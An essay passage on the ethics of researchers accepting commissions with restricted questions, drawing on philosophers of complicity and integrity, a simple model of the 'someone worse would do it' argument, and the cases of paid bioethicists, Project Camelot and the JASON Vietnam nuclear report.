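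Most researchers on restricted commissions probably don't set out to deceive anyone. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, offers a more useful category for them, negligent misleading, which means making a claim that is likely to mislead without taking enough care to avoid this. Her example is a public health official who knows that COVID-19 tests are in short supply and truthfully announces that confirmed cases are falling, without considering how many listeners don't know about the shortage. An engineer who reports 0.1% without considering how councillors will read it makes the same mistake.

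Saul calls it third-party misuse when the official explains the shortage and someone else edits the explanation out. She thinks even careful experts sometimes need to respond to such misuse. When people misapplied work by Mebane, an expert on statistical signs of election fraud, to the 2020 American election, he quickly wrote a new paper to correct them. How responsible a researcher is for a sponsor's misuse of her report is a question about complicity.

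### The defence of conditional advice

Researchers may still answer a question that begins with "if". In *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber argued that science cannot decide between conflicting values, but that scientists can discuss the means to "a firmly given and presupposed end". Doctors can show how to keep a patient alive without asking whether life is worth living, and jurists can identify the legal rule that achieves a result without asking whether the law should exist. The University of Notre Dame's *Science as a Vocation* explains that Weber thought such knowledge had ethical value because it showed people what their aims required and what would follow from them. On this view, the engineer may accept that the city wants an incinerator and advise it on where to put one.

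Weber's argument supports sponsors only in part. Elected councillors may choose to pursue an incinerator, since that is an aim, but the claim that the filters will work is a prediction, which evidence could support or undermine. Weber held that a teacher's primary task was to make students recognise facts inconvenient to their own opinions, and the city's maintenance record could well be such a fact. He also called letting the facts "speak for themselves" the most unfair way of presenting a political position, which fairly describes printing 0.1% without comment.

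In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke defends answering narrow questions as one of four roles experts can play. *American Scientist* recounts his example of a visitor to a town who asks where to eat. A *pure scientist* describes a healthy diet. A *science arbiter* answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An *issue advocate* steers the visitor towards a favourite restaurant, and an *honest broker* provides information on all the restaurants.

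The engineer is a science arbiter, whom the Swiss Academy of Sciences' summary describes as someone who answers factual questions that the decision-maker thinks are relevant. But officials chose her questions, and the councillors who will make the decision might think the filters highly relevant if anyone mentioned them. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the arbiter as "willfully innocent of policy realities". A contract can require an arbiter to ignore those realities.

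According to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Pielke thinks scientists can only be advocates or honest brokers when uncertainty is high and people disagree about values. He also warns against stealth issue advocates, who hide advocacy behind science. He defines advocacy as narrowing the available choices, and the city's contract does this by leaving out the option of building nothing. If the engineer signs a report that doesn't mention this restriction, she helps the officials act as stealth advocates by making their argument for building look like an engineer's finding.

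### Douglas and the cost of being wrong

The philosopher Heather Douglas challenges the idea that a scientist can supply a neutral answer and leave its consequences to others. Her argument concerns **inductive risk**, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Evidence is never complete, so a researcher has to judge when she has enough, and in doing so she is already weighing the consequences of being wrong.

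The engineer, for instance, must decide whether six months of tests are enough to support the 0.1% figure for a well-kept filter. If she accepts it too readily, people on the estate may breathe toxic smoke, but if she demands too much evidence, the city may needlessly spend an extra $10 million on the railway yard. She can't tell from her test results which mistake is worse.

A defender of conditional advice can reply that she needn't accept a single figure, since she can report a range, perhaps 0.05% to 0.3%, and let the council weigh the errors. This is good practice, but it doesn't remove the problem, because she still has to decide whether her evidence is strong enough to support the range.

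Douglas's argument allows honest conditional answers, but not indifference to how people will use them. An error does far more harm if councillors take 0.1% as the risk to the estate than if they take it as a fact about filters, so if they are likely to take it as the risk to the estate, the engineer should want stronger evidence or a clearer warning. The argument also applies to the city, which told her to assume that the filters work. In doing so, it accepted a claim without evidence and decided on behalf of the people downwind that the risk of being wrong was acceptable.

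### Three tests of an honest conditional answer

Weber and Pielke give good reasons for letting researchers answer limited questions, and Douglas gives a good reason for holding them to conditions when they do. A conditional answer is honest if it is always reported with its condition, the audience can assess that condition, and somebody else is free to examine it.

The condition has to appear wherever the answer does, including in the summary and the press release. Even this may not be enough, as the headlines about the British fracking review suggest. Readers also need some way to judge whether the condition is likely to hold. A councillor who doesn't know what maintenance is normal learns very little from "assuming normal maintenance". The freedom of others to investigate is important because a clearly stated assumption can still be false, and the contract prevents the engineer from finding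 out.

The British review of student finance could answer its narrow question without misleading readers. The government published the review's terms, so the panel could state alongside its advice that it had to assume students should contribute, and readers could check this. Whether students or taxpayers should pay is largely a political question, and voters can form a view on it without seeing secret records. The terms also did not stop other economists from calculating the cost of free tuition.

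The incinerator report fails if it gives the council only the 0.1% figure. If the city keeps its maintenance records secret, the report still fails even when the engineer adds that she assumed working filters, because councillors can't judge that assumption and nobody else can investigate it. Her contract forbids her to ask whether anyone will maintain the filters, but it may allow her to say what happens if nobody does. If she reports that the yearly chance of a dangerous release is 0.1% with maintenance and 20% without it, the councillors will at least know what to ask the officials.

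## Is a researcher who accepts responsible for what the limits conceal?

Suppose the engineer takes the job and reports both figures, 0.1% with maintenance and 20% without it. The city includes only the first in its press release. The council builds at the riverside, maintenance lapses, and smoke drifts over the estate. The engineer didn't write the press release or neglect the filters, but she supplied the number that made the riverside look safe, and she knew from her contract which question the city wanted to avoid.

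**Complicity** is responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else, so it requires a wrong. If the city leaves out the filters because another firm is studying them, and tells the council so, the engineer has nothing to be complicit in. If officials leave them out to hide from the council that there is no money for upkeep, they are deceiving it, and she may be helping them. Her complicity therefore often depends on the sponsor's motive, which she may not know.

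### Taking part in a wrong

Her defence is that she changed nothing, because the city would have built at the riverside anyway. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes two common-sense assumptions behind this defence. People think they are accountable for a harm only if their actions made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. When a large group does harm, every member may truthfully say that neither condition holds, and then nobody is accountable.

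In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) rejects this result, arguing that people are responsible for what they take part in, whether or not their own part changed the outcome. One of his opening cases is a person who helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. The designer needn't have worked on the fuel system, just as the engineer needn't have touched the filters. But Kutz also distinguishes people who jointly intend a wrong from those who only facilitate it by helping others without meaning to promote it. The engineer intends to help choose a site and doesn't intend to hide anything, so she is at most a facilitator.

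Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) gives a more practical account, in which complicity is a matter of degree. How much blame a person deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible she is for her contribution, how large that contribution is, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing knowingly is enough to make her complicit, even if she doesn't share that purpose or join in a common plan.

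By this measure, the engineer is less to blame than the officials, but she still bears some blame unless she had good reason to think they would pass on her warning. Exposing an estate to toxic smoke is a serious wrong. She read the contract and nobody forced her to sign it. Her figure was probably the main evidence the council considered. Only the last factor clearly favours her, since she wanted a fee and had no interest in deceiving anyone.

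Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that Lepora and Goodin's scale runs from "shady non-contributors", who have no causal connection to the harm, up to co-principals, who commit the wrong together. A colleague who hears about the contract and says nothing is a non-contributor. An engineer who helps officials word the exclusion so that councillors won't notice it is close to a co-principal. Lepora and Goodin also grade a contribution by how proximate, reversible and frequent it was. An engineer who keeps the right to publish a correction has made a more reversible contribution than one who signs away all control of her text. One who accepts such terms every year has done worse than one who accepts them once.

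She also contributes her name. Councillors can't check her calculations, so they rely on her reputation, and they may extend that trust to questions she never studied, as newspapers did with the British fracking review. A sponsor gains more from this when the researcher is better known, so a famous engineer who does careful work within bad limits may help to conceal more than a mediocre one would.

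Whether she should have refused is a separate question. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity, though wrong in itself, can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. They draw on experience of emergency medicine in conflict zones, where aid workers may have to compromise with militias to reach patients. An engineer can sometimes make a similar case, but she has to name the greater good and show that she could not have achieved it on better terms.

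### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person can have reason to refuse even when refusing makes things worse. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* sets out his example of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to a rival without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

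A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their consequences for everyone's welfare, has to tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarizes Williams's two complaints about this reasoning. The first is that it makes George responsible for what his rival would do, as if failing to prevent the rival's work were the same as doing it. The second is that it destroys George's integrity, because he has to treat the convictions he has built his life around as one more preference, to be dropped whenever acting against them would produce more welfare overall.

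Utilitarians can reply that the calculation omits George's possible misery at work and the chance that other chemists will follow his example. But these effects could be small. And if George ought to take the job, his guilt about taking it is mistaken, so it would be strange to decide the question based on that guilt.

The argument from integrity is weaker for the engineer than for George. He opposes the laboratory's entire purpose, while she may have nothing against incinerators. She has a comparable objection only if she thinks her profession exists to warn people about dangers and the contract requires her to keep quiet about one. Protecting her integrity also does nothing for the people downwind, who would probably prefer the less harmful report to an engineer with a clear conscience. The argument strongly supports her freedom to refuse, but it gives less support to the claim that everyone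 who accepts does wrong.

### The case for accepting

A limited report can still be useful. If the city is certain to build an incinerator, a careful comparison of costs and winds is better than a guess. If researchers had refused every commission with a fixed premise, the British government would have had no competent advice on student finance.

A researcher who accepts may also be able to widen the scope, as David Chavis planned to do in the child protection case. The engineer will meet the officials, visit the depot and perhaps discover that someone in the finance department shares her worries. But a researcher who hopes for this should ask herself what she will do if it fails. If she has no date by which she would resign or publish, the sponsor has little reason to agree to a wider scope.

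The argument researchers use most readily is probably the older chemist's, that someone worse will otherwise do the work. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, treats it as one of several arguments that one person's act is too insignificant to matter. He observes that most people don't take the argument very seriously when they look at particular cases, but he finds it very hard to challenge, especially for anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly on their consequences.

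This excuse is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that one's own contribution is too small to notice. Glover answers the weaker excuse with a story that Pomona College (2019) teaches as the Baked Bean Bandits. A hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, each of whom has a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one whole plate, each has plainly stolen someone's lunch. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is still equal to one lunch.

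The principle applies directly to agenda bias. Each of the twenty engineers who assumed working filters added only a little to the ministry's false confidence, but together they produced it, and each is responsible for a share. The principle doesn't answer the older chemist, though, because he claims that someone else would make a larger contribution than George, not that George's would be small.

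### When the replacement argument works

His claim depends on how likely a substitute is and how much worse the substitute would be. Let V be the value to society of the researcher's report and W the value of a substitute's report, both measured against having no report, which counts as zero. Let p be the chance that the sponsor finds a substitute if the researcher refuses.

If she accepts, society gets V. If she refuses, it gets W with probability p and otherwise nothing, which is worth pW on average. Accepting therefore does better when

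V > pW

Suppose that V is −2, because the engineer's honest figure will still lead the council to the wrong site, and that W is −5, because the substitute would also use only summer wind records. Accepting is better when −2 > −5p, so she should accept only if p, the chance of a substitute, is above 0.4. If p is 0.7, refusing does society 3.5 units of harm on average, and accepting does 2. If p is 0.2, refusing does only 1.

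The argument works only if the substitute would be worse than she is. If other engineers are as careful as she is, W is also −2. Refusing is then better if there is any chance that the city will find nobody, and otherwise makes no difference. Most researchers probably think they are more careful than their rivals, and they can't all be right. They also want the fee, which gives them a reason to overestimate both p and the rival's faults.

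A less careful substitute might do less harm than a respected engineer, because councillors might ignore a shoddy report from an unknown firm but act on hers. If that makes V −4 and W −3, she should refuse even if a substitute is certain to take the job. The substitute might also be better than she is. If V is 1 and W is 4, perhaps because a more eminent rival would have persuaded the city to release its maintenance records, she should accept only if p is below 0.25.

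The sum also leaves out the chance that refusing changes the sponsor's mind. Suppose that if she refuses, there is a 50% chance that the city finds a substitute, a 30% chance that it drops the exclusion and commissions a full study worth 4, and a 20% chance that it does nothing. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.3 × 4 = −1.3, which is better than −2, even though the chance of a substitute is still above 0.4. Conditions can also change the result. If the right to publish her warning raises V from −2 to 1, she should accept, as long as the substitute would still do harm.

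### When other researchers refuse too

The engineer has to estimate p, but p depends on what other engineers do, and they are estimating it as well. Suppose that five others could do the job and that each would independently accept with the same probability. As before, V is −2 and W is −5.

| Chance that each of the five would accept | Chance of a substitute (p) | Average value if she refuses | Better choice |
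|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | −4.8 | Accept |
| 20% | 67% | −3.4 | Accept |
| 10% | 41% | −2.05 | Accept, narrowly |
| 5% | 23% | −1.1 | Refuse |

She does less harm by taking the work if half of her colleagues would take it, but she should turn it down if almost all of them would refuse. If all six agree to refuse and keep to it, p is zero and the council gets no misleading report, a better result than she could achieve by accepting. A shared policy of refusal can therefore change what she should do, even though the commission, the sponsor and the quality of everyone's work stay the same.

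Accepting such work and refusing it can each become a self-sustaining habit, because a conscientious newcomer has reason to do what others in her profession do. Glover makes a related point about independence, which he thinks helps to create "a climate where social pressures are less". Pomona College (2021) uses his term "spirals" for these effects, in which an act that seems to make no difference does make some. A researcher who refuses publicly, as the sociologist Johan Galtung did when the US Army's Project Camelot invited him, can show others that they wouldn't be refusing alone.

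The table also shows how fragile the policy is. With five possible substitutes, a 10% chance that each will accept is enough to defeat it. With twenty, a 5% chance is enough, because there is then a 64% chance that at least one will accept. The policy works best in a small field, or one where the sponsor can use only people with a particular licence. It also has to bind the people least likely to want it. If five careful engineers sign a pact and a careless consultancy outside it accepts half of all such offers, the pact yields −2.5 on average, which is worse than letting a careful engineer do the work.

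When everyone else is keeping a pact to refuse a commission, an engineer who cares only about the public has no reason to break it, but one who also cares about her fee does, because she would be the only bidder. Professions therefore tend to need a written rule with penalties. The auditors' rule on engagements whose scope the client limits is partly a shared policy of refusal. Such a rule should cover only commissions whose likely effect is harmful, because researchers who refuse when V is positive deprive the public of something useful.

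### The dispute over paid bioethicists

Bioethicists had no such rule when drug and biotechnology companies began to hire them. The companies put them on advisory boards, paid them to assess planned research and often asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. The dispute that followed was mostly about payment rather than forbidden questions, but both sides used the arguments above.

*Pharma Buys a Conscience* (Elliott 2001) is the best-known attack. Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, thought it unseemly for ethicists to share in the profits of companies they were supposed to judge. His more important objection was about credibility. He wrote that ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs", since a company can answer its critics by pointing out that it has consulted experts, even if it ignores their advice.

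Elliott also described a special issue on the antidepressant Prozac that the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published in its journal. One article, by the psychiatrist David Healy, accused manufacturers of selling psychiatric illnesses to sell drugs. Eli Lilly, which makes Prozac, cited the issue when it withdrew its annual gift of $25,000, the center's largest from any company. Some bioethicists took comfort from the fact that the editors had published the articles anyway, but Elliott thought that if ethicists have to choose between their scholarship and their funders often enough, they will eventually choose the funders.

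Defenders of ethics consultants compared them to auditors, whom companies also pay and who stay honest because they need a reputation for integrity. Elliott replied that an outsider can check an audit and catch an accountant who ignored false books, but can't easily tell whether an ethicist changed her mind for good reasons or for money. The engineer is more like the auditor, because another engineer could test her figure, but nobody can check her work on a question she had to leave out.

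Two American professional societies already had a task force working on the subject in July 2001, according to *And now, ethics for sale?*, a magazine article from that month reprinted by GMWatch. The task force's report was therefore not simply a reply to Elliott's September essay. *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubler and colleagues, 2002) presents its conclusions, which the two societies did not endorse. The task force wanted companies to seek out paid consultants. Its main argument, which Elliott later quoted in *Not so public relations* (2003), was that bioethics would affect what companies do "only if bioethicists can be part of the dialogue".

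This argument, that insiders can widen the scope, has some force. A company's critics may not hear about a doubtful trial until it is over, whereas a consultant might see the plan. But "only if" is too strong. The articles that upset Eli Lilly came from outsiders, and the company evidently noticed them. The argument also came partly from people with a stake in it. Elliott had named two of the task force's authors, Nancy Dubler and Arthur Caplan, as advisers to companies. That doesn't make them wrong, but it makes independent evidence of their influence more important. A commentary in the same issue of the journal, *Who will watch the watchers?* (2002), called the report's publication a "troubling moment" for the field.

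In *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, Laurie Zoloth defended paid consulting. She pointed out that hospitals pay ethicists too, and that "all money comes from somewhere". She also doubted that working for nothing would solve the problem, because an unpaid adviser still gains access to power and secret knowledge, and can build a career on them. She wanted consultants to work in groups, disclose their clients and regard themselves as responsible to society. Her point about unpaid work is a good one, and it applies to any researcher who accepts a sponsor's limits in return for access. It supports Elliott's worry about independence, though it weakens his case for focusing on money.

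Independent evidence is scarce. Brian, in a 2012 dissertation, interviewed members of bioethics boards at SmithKline Beecham, Advanced Cell Technology and Eli Lilly, and judged the critics' dismissals premature because so little was known about what such boards did. But the companies and board members would not share sensitive papers. At Advanced Cell Technology, no current scientist or executive would give an interview, and the only minutes available were from the first meeting, which a board member read aloud. Brian sometimes found a significant gap between what members thought they had achieved and what their work seemed to have changed. This is reason to doubt advisers who say they improved a company from within, though it doesn't show that they failed. On the other side, Elliott conceded that there was no evidence that commercial review boards, which companies pay to approve their trials,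 did a worse job than the volunteer boards in universities and hospitals.

A company may not need to influence its consultant. *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations* (Rasmussen, 2006) describes "cherry picking", in which a company reads the literature, finds a bioethicist who already agrees with its plans and asks for her honest opinion. This is the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner modelled, with moral views in place of laboratory methods. Rasmussen thinks the bioethicist does no wrong, since she says what she believes and may not know why the company chose her. Lepora and Goodin's account supports this as long as she doesn't know the reason. Once she has reason to suspect it, she can hardly claim that she contributes unknowingly, and she could at least tell readers that respected colleagues disagree.

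Cherry picking also explains why a consultant who refuses may achieve so little. Bioethicists disagree about almost everything, so p is close to 1, and a company that loses one congenial adviser can find another. A collective refusal would have been hard to organise, because anyone could call herself a bioethicist and, as Rasmussen notes, the field had no body to accredit its members. Still, the replacement argument is weaker here than it looks. If a company is mainly paying for respectability, a prominent bioethicist can deprive it of some by refusing, because an obscure replacement has less to offer.

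### Ethics washing

Critics of technology companies now make Elliott's complaint under the name **ethics washing**, which means using ethical language or an ethics board to look responsible without changing much. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies increasingly do this, and that they use talk of ethics to argue for less regulation. But she thinks the backlash has led to another error, "ethics bashing", in which people reduce moral philosophy to companies' ethics boards and codes, and come to see it as a communications strategy, a rival to political action or an ivory-tower distraction from practical problems.

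Bietti answers that ethics is a mode of inquiry. It lets people question any practice, including setting up ethics boards, and doesn't prescribe a board or a code of self-regulation. Harcourt (2026) worries instead about the critics, arguing in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticising AI can become a way for people to obscure their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

Bietti gives philosophers a good reason not to abandon ethics because companies misuse it, but her answer is less reassuring for a philosopher whose contract rules out certain questions. Suppose a company asks a philosopher how to word the consent form for a face-recognition product and forbids her to ask whether it should sell the product. She may improve the form, and the people who sign it may be better informed. But if ethics is an inquiry that can question any practice, the company has ruled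 out part of it, and she shouldn't let the company advertise her work as an ethical review of the product.

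## What happened when researchers refused, accepted or resigned?

A researcher thinking of refusing has to guess what the sponsor will do without her. Three American national security cases show what some sponsors did. A sociologist turned down an Army study of revolutions and then helped expose it. Four physicists wrote a report on nuclear weapons in Vietnam and left ethics out. A psychologist resigned from a task force on interrogations, while a colleague stayed on and later gave outsiders access to its emails.

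### Project Camelot

In 1964 the Special Operations Research Office, which American University in Washington ran with Army money, began planning Project Camelot, a study of revolutions and guerrilla wars in developing countries. The planners wanted a model that would predict when a society was about to turn violent and show how to prevent it. Rohde (2007), in *Counterinsurgency on Contract*, puts the budget at $4 million to $6 million over three to four years, which would have made Camelot the largest social science project in the United States since World War II. The researchers would compare 21 conflicts since 1940, study five countries that seemed close to revolution, and test the finished model on a single country. Rex Hopper, the sociologist in charge, invited dozens of American scholars and a few foreign ones. The project was not classified, and its task statement named the Army as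 sponsor.

Camelot's design excluded the question of whether a government deserved a revolution. A planning document of December 1964 referred to the Army's responsibility to help friendly governments deal with "active insurgency", so the researchers would study how a government could avoid one. Andrés Aylwin, who led the Chilean parliament's inquiry, complained that the planners cared about unemployment and hunger only as causes of rebellion and had no interest in curing them.

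Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then teaching in Santiago, received a synopsis and a written invitation from Hopper. He declined in a letter that Diuguid (1966) quotes in *A Year After Camelot*. Galtung wrote that the proposal "smacks more of upper class management" than any he had ever seen, and he called it an insult to Latin America. He disliked its sense of "we studying them" and thought it leaned heavily towards exploring American military intervention. He said the Army's support was not his reason for declining. In a later letter to Chile's interior ministry, he added that the project disguised a political purpose as science and that its high salaries would upset the market for Latin American social scientists.

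Horowitz, the sociologist who edited the main collection of essays on Camelot, gives a different account. In Rohde's summary of it, Galtung could not accept the American Army as a force for progress and did object to a counterinsurgency study paid for by the Defense Department. The two accounts are similar, since most of what Galtung disliked in the design was the Army's assumptions. But the letter is better evidence of what he told Hopper.

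Galtung developed the argument more fully in a later article, *Después del proyecto Camelot*. He argues that a research project is political when its design already expresses one side's view, so that the findings can serve one course of action and not another. He finds other tests inadequate. Military money can't be the test, because private organisations also pay for slanted research. Nor can the usefulness of the results to one side, since that would rule out most serious social research. Secrecy is a warning sign, but a researcher may keep a report secret to protect the people in it. Intentions are unreliable because a sponsor with a political aim may fail to build it into the study, and one without any such aim may not notice the politics of its own questions.

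Camelot failed this test badly. Galtung thought the planners could easily have added a study of how oligarchies dominate and exploit people, but he could not imagine them keeping the contract if they added research on how to help friendly insurgents overthrow a dictator. Researchers can find an unwritten exclusion by asking which relevant question they could not propose without losing the work. Galtung also invited readers to imagine the Soviet defence ministry, early in 1956, sending sociologists to study unrest in Hungary and Poland so that its army could better help friendly governments. Most Americans would have seen at once that other questions about Hungary deserved an answer.

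### How the project ended

Camelot continued after Galtung's refusal. In April 1965 Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, came to Santiago to interest Chilean scholars in it. He had arranged with Hopper's office to find out whether some research in Chile was feasible, although Chile was not on the planners' list of countries. He told people that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying. Galtung quotes a letter in which the rector of the Catholic University said that someone had carefully deleted every mention of the Army from the design Nutini handed out.

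Galtung had the task statement and told his colleagues what was in it. One of them, Edmundo Fuenzalida, confronted Nutini at a lunch on 23 April. By Galtung's second-hand account, the host had begged Fuenzalida beforehand to say nothing. On 3 May Raúl Urzúa, who directed the Catholic University's school of sociology, told Nutini that the university would not take part. The Chilean academics still kept the matter largely to themselves for about a month. Around the start of June some of them told the finance minister, and at some point Urzúa gave the full plan to the editor of the Communist newspaper *El Siglo*, which began printing it in mid-June.

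The American ambassador, Ralph Dungan, learned of the project from the Chilean press and sent an angry cable to Washington. The State Department and the Defense Department blamed each other. On 8 July, hours before a congressional inquiry into their quarrel was due to open, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled Camelot. In August President Johnson barred the government from sponsoring any foreign research that the Secretary of State thought would harm foreign relations.

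TRANSCEND's *Whistleblowing for Equitable Geopolitics Part 2*, from a site linked to Galtung, overstates one whistleblower's role by crediting him alone with the cancellation. Nutini's lie added to what there was to expose, and *El Siglo* had a plan to print only because of Urzúa's copy. If the ambassador had known about the project from the start, the two departments might have settled the matter quietly. Diuguid thought jealousy among the Chileans contributed as much to the denunciation as anger at foreign interference did. Galtung complained that people kept explaining the affair by such accidents to avoid discussing what was wrong with the project. He was right about the ethics, but the accidents probably explain much of the timing.

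The partnership between social science and the military also survived Camelot's cancellation, Rohde argues. By the end of 1965, the office that had run Camelot faced more security classification and more restrictions on its research designs, and the State Department could intervene in its work. Later, private companies with little connection to universities took up foreign research. Sztankai (2024) adds in *Project Camelot* that the Army kept paying for such studies as classified research. The scandal had begun because Camelot was open enough for a foreign sociologist to receive its documents in the post, and a critic in Santiago would have found it much harder to read the documents of its successors.

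Chilean researchers also suffered for it. Mario Planet, who headed the University of Chile's journalism school, had to cancel an opinion survey because people would not cooperate. Pollsters reported more refusals, particularly among educated people. A poll taken that August found that only 16% of respondents had heard of Camelot, but they were the best educated, and all of them condemned it. Galtung wrote that if the project had run for years before anyone learned who was behind it, it would have ended Latin American social science for ten or twenty years.

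### The argument for working with governments

Most of the scholars who joined Camelot hoped to change American policy by informing it, and did not think they were helping to crush revolutions. Jessie Bernard, a sociologist on the project, said its driving idea was that people could reach "the goals sought by violence" by peaceful means. Another participant, Robert Boguslaw, described it as an attempt to find nonmilitary solutions to international problems.

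The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool made the best-known defence of this hope in *The Necessity for Social Scientists Doing Research for Governments*. He argued that governments would act more humanely if they understood the societies they dealt with, and that social science was the best way to gain that understanding. In his view, scholars who refused to work for governments would leave the decisions to officials who knew less.

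Galtung thought Camelot's participants were sincere but unrealistic. He argued that officials are much better at manipulating intellectuals than the reverse, because manipulation is part of an official's job. He also thought that gentle manipulation of another country was still intervention. People in Latin America had told him they would rather face soldiers, because then at least they knew what was happening. Several times he had heard Latin American leftists show the same confidence as the participants, suggesting that they join Camelot, take the Americans' money and sabotage the project from within.

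Pool's case for social scientists working with governments is good in general, but it is weaker as a case for accepting Camelot's terms, because better information makes a government more humane only if some of it can count against what the government already wants to do. The most valuable finding Camelot could have produced for Washington was that a particular regime deserved to fall, and the project's design did not allow for that finding.

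In his 1965 article *The Life and Death of Project Camelot*, Horowitz criticised both the scholars and the government. He thought the participants had been free to disagree about methods but had not asked whether a successful revolution might be desirable. He also disliked that the government had cancelled the project to end a political embarrassment, not because anyone had judged it bad research, and that Johnson's order gave diplomats a say over what scholars could study. In *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research*, Hunt (2007) quotes Horowitz's prediction that Camelot's fate "may prove to be the harbinger of vast changes" in the social sciences.

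Galtung was less hostile to participation than his letter suggests. He wrote that it would have been honest for the Army to launch Camelot openly as a mixture of politics and science, and that scholars who shared its outlook could then have joined while others stayed away. McNamara cancelled Camelot before the research began, so nobody can say whether it would have made American policy gentler, as Bernard hoped.

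### The JASON report on nuclear weapons

JASON was a group of academic scientists who advised the Defense Department, mainly during summer studies. In *What is JASON?* (2003), the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled that some of them were at a party in the spring of 1966 when a senior military man with access to President Johnson remarked that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, Dyson had named the speaker as Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and remembered slightly different words. Dyson did not know whether Taylor was joking. He and three colleagues, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, decided to find out what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

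*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) considered nuclear weapons that armies use against military targets on the battlefield. It assumed that the war would stay within the region and that the great powers would not attack each other's homelands. The researchers said they left out the bombing of cities because they wanted to keep to technical military analysis and avoid "political and moral judgments". But a short section warned that the political consequences of using tactical nuclear weapons would be uniformly bad and could be catastrophic, so of politics and ethics, they really left out only ethics.

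The authors chose this limit themselves. The report uses "we" when it explains the exclusion, and Weinberg confirmed the point after the government released the text in 2002. In *What is JASON?*, he says it was clear from the beginning that they should not raise ethical issues, because doing so would cast doubt on their impartiality and readers would feel just as able as the authors to judge them.

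The sponsor's part in choosing the subject is less certain. The Pentagon paid for JASON's work as a block, and the members picked their own topics after talking to officials. McNamara agreed to the list and may have suggested the nuclear question himself, but Deitchman, a defence analyst who supported that summer's study, couldn't be sure when he wrote *An Insider's Account* nearly 40 years later. Even if McNamara did suggest it, nobody involved has said he told the authors to leave out ethics.

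They argued against using the weapons because the United States had much more to lose. North Vietnamese and Viet Cong soldiers moved in small groups under forest cover and offered few targets. Nuclear blasts could block trails with fallen trees, but 50,000 men could reopen many of them in a month or two, and the same trees could not be blown down again. Replacing the existing bombing of supply lines would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. American forces were crowded into 14 vulnerable bases. If the Soviet Union supplied guerrillas with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, a coordinated strike could essentially destroy America's ability to fight in Vietnam. The authors had spent only three months of working time between them and called almost all their conclusions tentative, but they judged that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage if only the United States used them, and serious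 military harm if the enemy responded in kind.

This was an honest way to give conditional advice, because the authors said what they had left out, and generals did not need secret data to ask whether using nuclear weapons was wrong. Leaving out the moral question probably made the report more persuasive to readers who would have dismissed a moral appeal from four professors.

It was also a gamble, because if Vietnam had offered better targets and the American bases had been safer, the same kind of analysis would have supported using the bomb, and the report would have contained no moral argument against it. Weinberg says that the analysis was honestly done, but that its conclusions were pretty much what the authors had expected, and that for ethical reasons he would not have helped to write the report if he had expected different ones. Ethics therefore influenced whether the report was written,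 but not its contents. An official reading it in 1967 would have assumed that its authors were ready to report either answer, when at least one had joined only because he expected a particular one. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and another analyst with clearance could have checked them.

No known document shows that the report changed policy. Weinberg never learned whether it had any effect, or even whether anyone had seriously considered using the weapons. Dyson remembered no official reaction and said that the report "disappeared from sight". Deitchman, however, infers that McNamara read the study and put a stop to talk of using nuclear weapons. He had often heard military planners talk about dropping "a few nukes" on the mountain passes into Laos, but he heard no such talk when he returned to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966. Yet he recalls no discussion of the nuclear question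 when the group briefed McNamara, who wanted to talk instead about a proposed barrier of sensors against infiltration. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research director, did not remember being briefed on the report.

In 2003 Peter Hayes, whose Nautilus Institute had obtained the report's release, pointed out to Deitchman that in February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had asked for planners to examine nuclear options for relieving the besieged American base at Khe Sanh. Deitchman replied that conventional firepower had made them unnecessary there. He may be right, but the request shows that the idea had not gone away. Levi writes in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that policymakers shelved the nuclear option after the physicists argued against it. Policymakers did not use the weapons, but the timing alone is not evidence that the report was the reason.

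The report's text was secret but its title was not, so colleagues in Europe saw Dyson's name beside the words "nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia" and assumed the worst. As long as the report stayed classified, Weinberg could not explain what it said, and its scope statement could help only people who were allowed to read it.

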